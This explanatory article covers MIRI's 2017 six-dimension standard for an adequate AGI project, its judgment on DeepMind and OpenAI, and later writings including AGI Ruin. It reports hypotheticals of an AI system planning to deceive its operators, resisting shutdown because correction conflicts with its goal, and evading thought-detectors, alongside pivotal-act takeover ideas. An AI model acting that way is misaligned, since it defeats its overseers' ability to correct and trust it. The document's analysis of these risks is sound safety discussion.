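# MIRI's judgment that no frontier AI company is an operationally adequate project

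## The 2017 criteria for an adequate AGI project

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose stated mission is to ensure that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact on the world. It mainly studies alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its builders intend. Its chief concern is aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do the full range of human intellectual work. Co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky is its best-known writer. Nate Soares ran MIRI as Executive Director in 2017. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Soares became President and Malo Bourgon became chief executive in 2023.

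At the end of 2017, MIRI described the kind of organisation it thought could build AGI without a catastrophe, which it called an "operationally adequate" project, and judged that none existed. The judgment comes from two texts. In December 2017, MIRI published a strategy update as part of an appeal for donations. A month earlier, Yudkowsky had written a longer private document, an informal answer to an AI researcher who had asked him to list the qualities of a good project. It became public, lightly edited, on 30 May 2022 as Yudkowsky (2022), *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*.

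Both texts date from 2017, the year MIRI's senior staff announced in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) that they thought AGI was probably closer than they had previously believed. They still expected somebody to build it, and they wanted the builder to be an adequate project. The 2017 claim is therefore about organisations. It is narrower than the claim that no existing alignment plan is sound, and much narrower than the claim that nobody should build AGI at all, which MIRI adopted only later, when it supported a global halt.

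### Reasoning backward from a good future

MIRI (2017) argued in *MIRI's 2017 Fundraiser* that such a project is needed. It started from the outcome it wanted, asked how that outcome was most likely to come about, and then asked the same question about each answer until it reached something people can do today.

The chain starts from a good long-run future. MIRI thought nobody could yet say much with confidence about what such a future looks like, and that anyone who rushed to lock in one conception of it would probably make catastrophic mistakes. Humanity therefore needs a stable period in which to gain knowledge and judgment, and perhaps to solve alignment for fully autonomous systems. Before that can begin, the "acute risk period", when some actor could cause human extinction by building unaligned AGI, has to end. MIRI argued that this must come first because people who make irreversible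 decisions about the far future while a catastrophe is looming will make them badly.

MIRI thought several technologies might end the acute risk period, and expected the first one available to come from AGI. It thought an early AGI could end this period by automating a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks, without anyone having to trust it with open-ended goals. MIRI thought the builder might be anything from a small Silicon Valley startup to a large multinational collaboration.

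MIRI wanted this first system to be a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the capabilities needed for the job. Yudkowsky (2017) had given the reason earlier that year in *Limited AGI*: a system that only has to carry out limited tasks may need only limited powers. He added that good limitations are harder to design than they look, because more power helps with almost any task and a system would tend to acquire it. In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained that "minimal" referred to the system's capabilities, after some readers took the phrase to mean "minimally aligned" and thought MIRI was advising developers to do as little alignment work as possible. He wrote that developers should over-engineer for safety and also keep the system weak, since every further capability has to be aligned and could fail. He also wrote that a good plan should still work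 or fail safely if the system turns out much smarter than intended.

MIRI then gave two factors that would explain success if somebody did build such a system. An adequate project would need a technological edge and an understanding of its own system. The requirements for adequacy were strong opsec (operational security, the protection of code and knowledge against theft), research closure (the ability to keep results inside the project), trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good, security mindset, sufficient resources and a high priority on alignment work. The project's technological lead had to be large enough to leave substantial time for safety work.

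The word before "adequate" varies between copies. MIRI's website has "operationally adequate", as does Bensinger's 2022 quotation of the passage in the comments on Yudkowsky's document. "Strategically" was probably the original word, because it appears in the copy that MIRI (2017) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and in a reader's quotation in the discussion under Bensinger's clarifications. The list of requirements is identical in both versions.

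An organisation could in principle satisfy every item on the adequacy list and still fail because it did not understand its own system well enough. MIRI set a high bar for this understanding, which it called "white-boxed". Developers should know how their system breaks problems down and which part is working on what, well enough to account for all of its AGI-grade computation. They should be able to state and check every basic assumption behind their claim that the system is safe, and should modify the system only in ways that preserve their ability to give such an account. MIRI did not expect most approaches to AGI to allow this after the fact without delays of several years. The last step in the chain was therefore to steer the field early toward designs that people can understand and align, and MIRI aimed its own research there.

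MIRI called this its "mainline" success story, meaning the one it would be least surprised to see if things went well. It thought other routes were less likely but still worth some of the world's effort. Bensinger also clarified that the chain was not MIRI's organisational plan and that MIRI was not trying to build AGI.

### The act that ends the acute risk period

MIRI calls the decisive step a pivotal act, a single large action, done with an aligned AI, that stops anyone else from building a catastrophic one. The term is defined on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained alignment concepts. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* explains that it refers to actions that make "a large positive difference a billion years later", and that it is a guarded term, one that people will want to stretch but should not. An earlier version of the definition also covered events that destroy the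 world. In the November document, Yudkowsky instead described "a minimal act" after which nobody else will destroy the world shortly.

Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that melts the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI systems. He does not propose doing this. In a passage that Bensinger quoted under Yudkowsky's document, he explained that he chose the example to show how powerful the act must be and how far outside acceptable politics it will fall, and that the act he really has in mind would be easier to align. He thought an act was necessary because, in the best case, there will be between three months and two years in which only a few actors have AGI, and after that too many will have code that destroys the world once somebody turns its intelligence up.

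In 2022, two commenters raised objections to this part of the plan that bear on the criteria. Mitchell Porter said that it amounts to an organisation taking over the world with AGI and installing an interim regime, which would be greatly tempted to use its power for other things. He preferred to work out in advance what a superintelligence (an AI far beyond humans at nearly all intellectual work) ought to want, and to spread that knowledge widely. Bensinger agreed that the moral hazards were serious but said they were better than extinction. He added that going straight to a superintelligence with humanity's values also means taking control of the world, with less time to think about what direction to take.

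Vanessa Kosoy doubted that a limited task is the easier target. She argued that an agent's goals are a natural concept that might have a compact mathematical description, whereas "without undesirable side effects" is much more complex than it sounds. Yudkowsky replied that nobody has humanity's goals written down, and that extracting them for situations far outside any safe training data would be much harder than training a system to accept limits and correction. Bensinger conceded that she might be right about the relative difficulty, but he could not see anyone getting the ambitious version running within the first few months or years of AGI, and he thought the world would not have longer.

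Porter's worry largely explains why two of MIRI's criteria concern character and control. A project that can perform a pivotal act will, for a while, have power that no outsider can check.

### The six dimensions

The researcher had asked what would count as "minimal, adequate, and good" performance on each quality. Yudkowsky said that he tends to divide things sharply into adequate and not adequate, but then described several levels of performance. The lowest is "token", and he also counts "improving" as inadequate. He described an "excellent" level for only three of the six qualities.

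| Dimension | Token | Improving | Adequate | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody with legal or practical power opposes the very idea of aligning AGI or wants an AGI in every household | A contract gives control of the intellectual property to the alignment-aware silo instead of the board | The whole command structure, board included, understands the difficulty and danger; the board accepts that technical leaders may have disk-erasure measures ready in case it tries to open-source the AI | No local authority can step in and undo safety measures |
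| Closure | Staff accept that some colleagues want to keep code and ideas secret; not publishing has a moderate personal cost | A group that understands the need for secrecy works in a closed silo with the leaders' approval | Everyone understands and agrees with closure; information stays in a silo unless the whole project needs it | None given |
| Opsec | Random people cannot wander through the building | "Your little brother" cannot steal the work; staff use encryption, and silo members sign non-disclosure agreements | Major governments cannot steal the work unnoticed without a nonroutine effort; every member passes clearance-style screening; the AGI runs in an airgapped, guarded server room | Military-grade or national-security-grade protection |
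| Common good commitment | No open praise of dictatorship; no direct answerability to Trump or Putin; vague talk of everyone getting a share | Leaders and staff openly favour being nice to people and eventually building a good civilisation; they would release a cancer cure if they had one | An explicit long-run commitment to something like humanity's considered wishes; in the short run, avoiding harm to humanity comes first; moral humility affects policy | None given |
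| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely see that an AI will not automatically do what the boss wants; some staff at least pretend to do technical work on this | The safety group's output is neither obvious nor wrong; leaders expect alignment to take some extra effort | A technical lead with full security mindset has proven able to originate deep alignment measures and has effectively unlimited political capital; everyone expects terrific difficulty | None given |
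| Requisite resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract donors and good researchers | Roughly the level of Facebook's AI lab; can reach an unusual goal a year or more ahead of the field | A two-year lead on anyone else, with no obvious way for rivals to catch up | One major project that much of the research community sees as the one good people join |

**Trustworthy command** covers legal and practical control of the project's intellectual property, including a running AGI. The comments on *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* include a short version published before the full document, which says that leaders without technical roles cannot interfere, and will not object, if the technical leaders need to delete a code base or abort the project. Yudkowsky knew of no incremental steps toward the "excellent" level that would not do harm. He imagined the government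 of Iceland suddenly understanding the situation and giving a project official approval and security, but thought that trying to arrange anything like this would probably make matters worse.

The case for **closure** is that safety and capability trade off against each other during development, so a careful project loses unless it has a lead, and it cannot keep a lead while publishing its ideas. Yudkowsky expected people to reply that someone else will publish a similar idea in six months anyway. He counted a project as "token" if people there still say this but a researcher can get away with not publishing. Commenters raised problems that he had not addressed. CronoDAS argued that secrecy breeds groupthink and removes people who might warn a project before it does something stupid. Ofer pointed out that researchers can quit and take what they know to a competitor, which neither silos nor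 guards prevent.

**Opsec** means protecting the code, and any information that would let a thief recreate it within about a year. Yudkowsky was thinking of theft by states, and he named Russian intelligence agencies. He ruled out renting computers from Amazon. But he doubted that a project should try for military-grade protection, because whoever can deploy that kind of force is unlikely to offer trustworthy command or a commitment to the common good.

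For an "adequate" rating on **common good commitment**, Yudkowsky asks leaders and staff to commit to something like coherent extrapolated volition, his name for roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. They should also refrain from acting on every idea that merely seems good to them. He remarked that if Google or Facebook had consistently thought this way, they would have worried much sooner about what social media does to people's thinking.

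Yudkowsky called **alignment mindset** "the real killer". It builds on "security mindset", a phrase from the security expert Bruce Schneier. In the dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, MIRI explained that ordinary caution falls short because some forces systematically push a system into odd states and can search through possibilities that its builders never imagined. An adequate project therefore writes down the assumptions behind its safety case and monitors whether they are true. It also needs somebody who can spot a deep flaw before it causes a disaster and invent a deep remedy where others would patch, and that person has to be in charge. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue from the same month, a security expert called Coral laughs at the idea of attaching an adviser to a project building a secure operating system. She wants three experienced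 professionals working full-time with high authority, one of them a cofounder. Yudkowsky also believed that he and Soares were among the very few people who can recognise this quality in others.

**Requisite resources** means money, computing power, talent and unpublished insights. The document is inconsistent about how large a lead the project needs over less cautious ones. In his opening summary Yudkowsky asks for one year or more, but in the ladder a one-year lead rates only "improving", and "adequate" takes two years. His other writing from 2017 suggests why two years might be the working requirement. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) wrote that alignment takes extra code and extra testing, and rules out doing everything the fastest way. Coral estimates the delay for secure software at two years or 50 percent more development time, whichever is less,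 and calls that a very optimistic lower bound. By her rule, a one-year lead is enough only if the careless version would take two years or less to build, and the careful project needs the full two years if the careless version would take four or more.

The fifth level of this scale, "unrealistic," describes a single global Manhattan Project with orders of magnitude more computing power than anyone else, no rivals, and ten extra years to get alignment right. Yudkowsky told readers not to try to create one, because they would fail to give it trustworthy command and would end up with one more dangerous competitor. He made some comparisons with more confidence than the evidence allowed. He guessed that the US National Security Agency would reach "improving" on resources if it entered the field, but a commenter, lc, replied that an intelligence bureaucracy cannot simply switch from spying to general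 research, partly because its leaders could not tell real progress from bluffing.

### Why one weakness is enough to fail

A project has to reach "adequate" on all six dimensions. In December, MIRI wrote of projects that meet "all of these conditions". Yudkowsky applied the same standard to DeepMind, which he considered the obvious candidate for adequate resources but said would still need to be adequate on the other dimensions.

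Each dimension guards against a different way of reaching the same disaster. A project might have excellent researchers and a long lead, but its board could decide to publish the code. Or the board might be wise, but a foreign agency could copy the code. In either case a less careful group now has a dangerous system, and the first project's strengths, including any extra money, do nothing to stop it.

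When two projects merge, the combined project takes the lower of their two grades on dimensions such as closure. If a project with "adequate" closure joins one with "improving" closure, the result is a closed silo inside an open organisation, which is only "improving". If a project that screens its staff thoroughly joins one that relies on non-disclosure agreements, the combined project has unscreened people on its staff. Yudkowsky said that similar remarks apply to the other dimensions, but resources must be a partial exception, since he listed merging with DeepMind among the ways a rival could become adequate on that one. A merger can therefore give a project a lead while weakening the qualities that make the lead safe to have. If Yudkowsky had had a great deal of money and wanted to get a serious contender out of OpenAI, he would instead have picked the researchers who could pass screening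 and founded a separate organisation around them.

Yudkowsky said that his "adequate" levels for closure and opsec rest on his mainline forecast, in which a project unavoidably spends at least a year with an AGI that it cannot yet align even for one minimal act. During that year, anyone with the code could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and immediately destroy the world. A leak to the public would therefore be fatal, and a leak to several governments very probably would be too, because at least one would get the alignment question wrong and each would fear the others. He thought that even leaked ideas would be enough for disaster, since a rival could use them to build an unalignable system with a tenth of the labour.

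Nearly everything in the opsec column follows if the year in Yudkowsky's scenario is real, and much of it loses its support otherwise. Someone who expects alignment to keep pace with capability, or a stolen system to be dangerous but containable, could accept all six headings and still set the thresholds well below his. Yudkowsky offered the scenario as his model of events and did not argue for it in the document.

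The bar for common good commitment also depends on the assumption that the first AGI will be much weaker than a superintelligence and will need constant supervision. It could not defend itself against an unrestricted superintelligence, so its operators would have to prevent anybody from creating one, and could not safely leave other projects much freedom. One group could then veto every later use of superhuman science, such as enhancing human intelligence or running human minds on computers. If that group has narrow values, the loss could be permanent. As an example of an outcome he thought plausibly much worse than extinction, Yudkowsky described a universe where 99.9 percent of thinking beings have no civil rights because somebody on Earth once decided that emulated minds were not people.

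### The verdict on DeepMind, OpenAI and everyone else

MIRI stated the judgment in one sentence of the strategy update: "We do not believe that any project meeting all of these conditions currently exists." It added that it saw various ways for projects to meet them, but it named no project and gave no reasons for the judgment. It also promised to say more about the criteria. A reader later asked, in the thread under *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, why nothing had appeared. The answer was that some of the topics were sensitive and that MIRI had repeatedly failed to find a wording it was comfortable publishing. The reply also briefly explained two of the criteria, trustworthy command and commitment to the common good. The graded levels and the assessments of particular projects stayed private until 2022.

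In private, Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly that a researcher who wanted to contribute to the common good had "literally zero projects they can join", and that no project was even close. He was describing the whole field, but the reasons he gave concerned DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, and OpenAI, then a two-year-old nonprofit. He mentioned Facebook's laboratory only as a comparison for size.

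He gave DeepMind a better chance than OpenAI. He guessed that it might be possible to save the Earth if DeepMind closed its research to the silo level, put adequate opsec in place, "somehow" acquired alignment mindset inside the silo, and allowed the silo to have trustworthy command. This implies that DeepMind lacked all four. He thought OpenAI was further behind on several dimensions. He considered its safety research significantly better than DeepMind's, but as far as he knew, none of it applied to serious AGI. He thought both had a long way to go on common good commitment, though he considered it one of the easier dimensions to fix. On alignment mindset, he put both in "the basement" of what he called the logistic success curve.

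MIRI explained that curve in the second security dialogue, and the explanation shows how limited Yudkowsky's praise for DeepMind's prospects was. Good advice multiplies a project's odds of success rather than adding percentage points. Coral takes a hopeless project with odds of 1,000,000 to 1 against it and imagines advice that improves them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1. The chance of success rises from 0.0001 percent to 0.0005 percent. For a project that starts at 15 percent, the same fivefold gain in odds would raise the chance to about 47 percent. When Yudkowsky wrote that a reformed DeepMind would "start to leave the floor", he meant that further effort would begin to matter, not that he expected the project to succeed.

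His most concrete reasons concern command. He thought that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, rightly cared about the welfare of artificial minds but wrongly expected AGI to be friendly by default, and so was liable to see attempts to align it as attempts to keep it "chained up". Elon Musk, who sat on OpenAI's board, had apparently wanted in December 2015 to open-source superhumanly capable AI. He judged that if Musk could sway a majority of the board, OpenAI did not reach even the token level. That grade was soon out of date, because Musk left the board in February 2018. The published version includes a note about his departure but no new grade for OpenAI.

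On alignment mindset, Yudkowsky looked for a complete account of how a system would be safe, with assumptions that others can break down and check. Besides himself, he had seen only Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, attempt one. He thought Christiano's scheme would require far too many resources and was circular in places, but he would not rule out a project with Christiano in technical command. He did not go through DeepMind's or OpenAI's published safety work to show where it fell short. On common good commitment, he said that such things as a mission statement or a fragile balance between humble and less humble leaders would not be enough, but he did not document that this described either laboratory. He gave the least support on opsec, reporting nothing about how either laboratory protected its code.

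## What MIRI said about the field and its plans in 2021 and 2022

In 2017, MIRI thought that an adequate project could end the acute risk period, but complained that none existed. In early September 2021, Yudkowsky explained why he doubted that even an adequate project would know how to do this. He was answering questions in a chat room from invited guests, most of them anonymous, and MIRI published an edited transcript that November.

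### Technical difficulty and the limits of coordination

A guest asked whether his grim outlook came mainly from technical or social difficulties, and he said technical. Even if a handful of leading projects cooperated perfectly, they would have between three months and two years to build an aligned AGI strong enough to stop the next group from building an unaligned one. He thought that was too hard. He expected DeepMind to reach AGI first and somebody else to follow within a year, or immediately if a foreign state stole the code. Anthropic, a new company founded by former OpenAI employees, might also hold back. But two years later, Facebook AI Research, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies stealing from one another would have the technology, and he could not see how the world would get past that point.

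In a preface to the transcript, Yudkowsky wrote that at least some of the top people at DeepMind and Anthropic seemed like the sort who would rather coordinate than destroy the world. He was pessimistic about what happens once the technology has spread beyond them, so his argument does not depend on those labs being badly led.

One guest objected that this sounded like a coordination problem after all, since humanity as a whole cannot agree not to build the thing. Yudkowsky replied that he had not been counting worlds with a "collective telepathic hivemind", and that the problem was technical relative to any remotely plausible level of coordination. His description of the problem as technical therefore depends on a political forecast. Someone who thinks governments could stop AI development for decades can accept everything he said about alignment and still call the problem one of coordination.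 MIRI moved toward this view when it later backed a halt.

In 2021 Yudkowsky saw little use in delay. When a guest suggested making the public afraid of AI research, he asked what good a delay of three months or two years would do if everybody dies at the end. He also worried that officials would treat the fear as a reason for their own government to build AGI first. The guest pointed out that public opposition had slowed human genetic modification by more than three months. Yudkowsky answered that it had blocked the good uses along with the bad ones and pushed the science into other countries. He thought this showed that nobody can steer a frightened public.

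He still had the 2017 criteria in mind. He wanted to test a few ideas in machine learning, but that required a sizeable closed project full of trustworthy people, and he thought nobody could currently run one. When a guest asked which of those requirements Anthropic failed, he did not go through them. He said that Anthropic looked like a package deal, that it would help if he could work with five particular people there on something kept separate from the rest of the company, and that he was unsure it was interested in doing much besides making existing kinds of model bigger. He wanted DeepMind to let researchers keep results within small groups without losing pay or promotion, because he expected any idea known to 150 people to leak in casual conversation. He trusted OpenAI less, since he considered its founding ideal of openness close to the worst strategy available. Nearly all of these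 remarks concern closure, and he said almost nothing about the other five dimensions.

He did respond to actual proposals, which he would do much less of in 2022:

- A guest suggested using AI only for well-specified tasks in which people understand why an action is good before they approve it. Yudkowsky agreed that this could be safe for weak systems but said that nothing so weak could save the world. An AI that designs molecular machines would be strong enough, but people cannot look at a DNA sequence and tell what will come of it.
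- Another guest proposed giving the human checkers AI assistants, an approach known as scalable oversight. Yudkowsky said he had seen no plausible account of how thoughts that people can oversee would add up to powerful outputs that they cannot oversee but can still trust.
- Steve Omohundro, who let MIRI use his name, wanted developers to deploy only systems with mathematically proven limits on their behaviour. Yudkowsky asked what the theorem would say. One can prove a bound on the rounding errors in a neural network, but rounding errors were never what was going to kill anybody.

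Omohundro answered the last point by saying that an engineer can formally describe a robot butler's position and the edges of its owner's property, and then prove that the robot will not leave. Yudkowsky replied that a system's learned picture of the world will match neither the world nor human concepts exactly, so a proof about the picture does not guarantee safety in the real world. The butler is a fair example of what formal methods might do for a limited machine, but it does not show how they would apply to a system that models the whole world. Omohundro himself wanted to stay well away from unconstrained agents until people understood them better.

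### "Death With Dignity" and the log-odds of survival

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post whose title announced a new "Death With Dignity" strategy for MIRI. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard, and that people should aim to help it die with slightly more dignity. Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, disliked the framing but summarised the underlying claim well, as the view that alignment is extremely hard and that nobody has a strategy that could plausibly work or is on track to find one.

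Yudkowsky illustrated this with an imagined scene at DeepMind. A researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks warns that the current system might be planning to deceive its operators. Managers ask what they should do about it, and nobody knows. They carry on because the warning is uncertain and rivals are close behind. Better managers would have stopped, but in his telling Facebook AI Research would then destroy the world instead, about a year later. Because the scene is invented, it offers no evidence about how DeepMind's managers would behave.

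Because the post appeared on April Fools' Day, readers were unsure how much of it Yudkowsky meant. At the end, when an imaginary questioner asks whether it is all a joke, he answers "of course", then tells the questioner to decide which mental world to live in by working out what is true. Bensinger clarified in a comment, endorsed by Yudkowsky and Soares, that the title and that one answer were jokes and the rest was Yudkowsky's honest opinion. He also wrote that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its researchers to adopt Yudkowsky's outlook.

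They also did not all share his numbers. Bensinger said that a plurality of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by influence over decisions, thought humanity's chances were very low. Five MIRI researchers had answered a survey he ran about a year before, and they put the probability of an AI disaster at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent. Five answers are too few to generalize to the whole staff, but they show that "MIRI thinks we are doomed" was too simple. Soares's estimate had moved both up and down. He reportedly put the chance of adequate safeguards at 5 percent in 2014, raised it to double digits after a conference in Puerto Rico where some key people impressed him, and later lowered it, partly because the politics worsened and partly because he decided that those people understood less than he had thought.

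"Dignity" has a definition. Yudkowsky measured it in humanity's log-odds of survival, the scale on which MIRI's logistic success curve becomes a straight line. If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and taking the logarithm to base 2 gives an answer in bits. An action that moves the probability from *p*₁ to *p*₂ is worth

log₂ [ *p*₂/(1 − *p*₂) ] − log₂ [ *p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) ] bits.

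A project that raises the chance of survival from 0.1 percent to 0.2 percent changes the odds from 1:999 to 1:499, which multiplies them by about 2.002. The base-2 logarithm of that is about 1.001, so the project adds almost exactly one bit. Yudkowsky joked that this doubles humanity's chances from 0 percent to 0 percent, since both figures round to zero. Adding the same tenth of a percentage point to a 50 percent chance would add only about 0.006 bits. Getting from 0.1 percent to an even chance takes about ten bits.

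The 0.1 percent figure is only an illustration. Yudkowsky gave no figure except zero, which Bensinger said was not literal. The measure is meant to keep people working when success looks remote. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* explains that it replaces a goal that has only two possible outcomes, survival or extinction, with one on which a person can always make some progress.

Log-odds need careful handling, as one reader pointed out. Suppose a gamble has an equal chance of leaving humanity's survival probability at 0.1 percent or at 1 percent. The overall probability is 0.55 percent, which is better than a certain 0.5 percent. But someone who averages the log-odds of the two outcomes gets about −8.3 bits, equivalent to only 0.32 percent, and will wrongly turn the gamble down. Working out the overall probability first and then converting it to bits avoids this mistake.

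### Why MIRI published the 2017 criteria in 2022

MIRI released the six dimensions two months after the April post. In the comments under Yudkowsky's document, Bensinger said that after years of unsatisfactory revisions he had proposed releasing the draft almost as it stood. Yudkowsky agreed, provided that the text included reminders throughout that it was a 2017 document.

The reminders matter to anyone citing the verdict on DeepMind and OpenAI, because MIRI was making its files public and did not present the old grades as a fresh assessment. Bensinger quoted the 2017 sentence about no existing project in the same discussion, but he did so to explain MIRI's strategy to Mitchell Porter and did not update it.

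More broadly, he said MIRI was publishing because it had become less sure which concrete actions would help most, and had come to think that survival was more likely if the wider community talked much more candidly. Yudkowsky and Soares also had fewer valuable uses for their time because they no longer focused on alignment research, so they gave up less by sharing MIRI's views.

When a reader asked whether that last piece of news was encouraging, Bensinger said it was discouraging. The two men felt that their past research had failed, and they knew of no new direction promising enough to work on themselves or to make MIRI's focus. Soares had already written in December 2020 that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had largely failed. Bensinger then refined his answer, noting that neither man had checked it. He said the research had produced some results, but too slowly for the time they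 thought was left before AGI. Other MIRI researchers were continuing it.

This is a large change from 2017, when MIRI hoped to steer the field toward designs that people can understand and then share its insights with leading developers. An adequate project would have used those insights. By 2022, MIRI's best-known researchers had nothing to share that they considered sufficient, so finding an adequate project would not have solved their problem.

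Bensinger still thought that trying to solve alignment directly was the most useful thing the world could do. He wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches, and then much of the field could move to whichever had worked best. He complained that few people were trying and that nearly all of them relied on optimistic assumptions, for example that good behaviour will carry over to new situations as well as ability does. He preferred research that would probably fail but could help in the world MIRI expected.

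### The case in *AGI Ruin*

MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of 43 reasons to expect AGI to be lethal, followed in June 2022. In the preamble, he said he would accept an AGI that carries out a pivotal task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and would count alignment as solved if anyone at all survived. He did not think the problem was impossible, and wrote that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. A careful project without such a textbook might need more than the two-year lead he had asked for in 2017, though with one it would presumably need less.

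In Section A, Yudkowsky argues that nobody can avoid the problem. AI can go far beyond human ability, and a system that does could kill everyone, so the first attempt at a dangerous level of capability has to work. Declining to build such a system does not help, because five more actors will be able to destroy the world within two years of the first, and a weak, safe system cannot stop them. In Section B, he argues that current methods will fail on that first attempt. Developers can train a system only where its mistakes are survivable, but its good behaviour must then hold where they are not. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection optimised people for passing on their genes, but they invented contraception once they became intelligent enough. Training shapes what a system does, but developers have no general way to give it a chosen goal or to check that it has that goal.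 Corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown, conflicts with almost any goal, because a system that is switched off cannot achieve its goal. People also cannot read a network's thoughts well enough to detect a plot, cannot check plans they do not understand, and cannot rely on several superintelligences to police one another.

Companies appear in these sections mainly in examples, though Yudkowsky criticised the leaders of Facebook AI Research for openly disdaining talk of AGI safety. In one hypothetical, DeepMind understands its system well enough to see the danger and refuses to run it, and Facebook AI Research destroys the world two years later. He also wrote that restraint by all the powerful actors together would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. He mentioned such a halt in passing and did not recommend it.

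### What items 37 to 43 assert, and what supports them

In the last seven items, Yudkowsky turned from the technology to the people working on it. He supported only the first of these claims, item 37, with a historical case. There he described how young scientists attack a hard problem with confidence, fail, and become the cynical veterans who warn the next generation. His example is the 1956 Dartmouth project, whose organisers thought that a well-chosen group of scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on at least one of a set of problems that included getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. He argued that the first serious failure with AGI would leave no veterans, so researchers should adopt the veterans' pessimism in advance. Dartmouth is good evidence that able people can badly underestimate a problem in AI, but it does not show that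 the first serious failure with AGI would also be the last. He relied on sections A and B for that claim.

His harshest charge, in item 38, is that the field of AI safety makes no real progress and could not recognise progress if it occurred. He explained this by saying that people choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, because that gets them published and funded. This is a plausible account of academic incentives, but he gave no example to support either the charge or the explanation. He had been more specific in the 2021 chat, where he made exceptions for a few people. He thought Paul Christiano's foundational ideas were all wrong but gave him credit for having some, and he thought Chris Olah's work on the inner workings of neural networks was important, though too slow. Item 38 omits these exceptions, which makes it easier to dispute.

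Items 39 and 41 of *AGI Ruin* concern the ability to notice lethal problems without being told about them. Yudkowsky linked this ability to security mindset and did not know how to teach it. He was still the one writing such a list after 21 years, and he concluded from this that no one else could. He allowed that others might have the knowledge but not the ability to write it up, though he doubted it. He did not consider that other researchers might not have written the list because they disagreed with it or thought their time better spent elsewhere.

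In the LessWrong discussion of *AGI Ruin*, a reader took Yudkowsky's real complaint to be that nobody else was adding to the list. The reader praised *Risks From Learned Optimization*, a paper on how training can produce a system with goals of its own, but guessed that Yudkowsky saw it as a publishable version of an idea he already had. The reader also doubted that Yudkowsky had worked everything out unprompted, because that did not quite fit Yudkowsky's own account of his intellectual development.

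Yudkowsky predicted that a billion dollars would produce mostly noise. He also predicted that paying famous geniuses from other fields $5 million each would not buy great alignment work, because they would not know where the real difficulties lay and funders could not judge the results without him. A commenter on the 2021 transcript had made a very similar proposal, to offer mathematicians such as Terence Tao $5 million for a year's work. Yudkowsky did not cite any failed attempt at this. He conceded that talented people in their twenties who had done their reading had a better chance than most, and he had somewhat more hope for large prizes paid after good work appears. His view also poses a problem for Bensinger's wish for hundreds of new attempts, because if nobody can tell good work from bad, the field will not know which attempts to follow.

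In item 42, Yudkowsky wrote "There's no plan" rather than "no project is adequate." He wrote that a world that survives has a written, public plan by now. He added that he can immediately point to gaping holes in every candidate plan, which implies that candidates exist. He also wrote that most organisations have no plan at all, because he has not taken the time to yell at them. Only the first of these last two claims could be true of a company with a long, detailed and mistaken plan.

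Yudkowsky did not go through the companies' plans to support either claim. Items 37 to 43 name no company, and none of the commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of his list applied the 2017 criteria to a company. Section B does contain objections that a reader could apply to any plan. A company that relies on human ratings has to deal with raters' systematic errors. One that trains its systems against a detector of bad thoughts has to explain why this will not produce bad thoughts that are harder to detect. These are serious tests, but they can reveal a flaw in a plan only if someone applies them to it. The closest Yudkowsky had come to doing that was in his 2021 exchanges with the guests, about proposals a few sentences long. Soares critiqued named research agendas later in 2022.

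Some readers still found the weaker version of the claim persuasive years later. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), a commenter wrote that not many concrete proposals for aligning superintelligent systems are free of known catastrophic flaws. That is easier to defend than the claim that none are, and it leaves open whether a plan for less powerful systems might be good enough for a while.

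In item 43, Yudkowsky gave more detail about a surviving world. Important people there look for flaws in their own plans instead of leaving that to critics, and half of the people who would have gone into string theory have gone into alignment. The description shows what he would like to see, but it does not show how far any real organisation falls short of it.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum disputed the underlying assumption that a plan must end in a pivotal act. The commenter wrote that many alignment researchers don't expect any project to get a vast lead, and that they expect smaller disasters and visible signs of misalignment well before any AI can destroy the world. These researchers therefore work on overseeing today's systems better, catching failures early and keeping careful projects ahead of careless ones. Yudkowsky wouldn't count this as a plan, because he expects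 faster progress and harder alignment, but the researchers do, and they haven't planned for his scenario because they consider it unlikely. The commenter also conceded that many people in the field had not thought about how to ensure overall success in either scenario.

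## MIRI's assessments of particular companies, 2022 to 2023

In the sixteen months after *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky and his colleagues commented on particular research plans and then on particular companies. These texts are the closest thing to evidence for MIRI's verdict. Only one applies the 2017 criteria by name, and none includes grades for any company on all six dimensions.

### Research plans and the "sharp left turn"

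In the first text, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, published in July 2022, Soares (2022) asked whether more than a dozen approaches would help with a problem he had described in his preceding post, *A central AI alignment problem*. He thinks that at some point an AI's abilities will rapidly start to carry over to many new kinds of task, but that its alignment will not. He calls this the "sharp left turn". A plan passed his test if it would help with this problem assuming it worked as its author hoped, even if Soares did not expect it to work.

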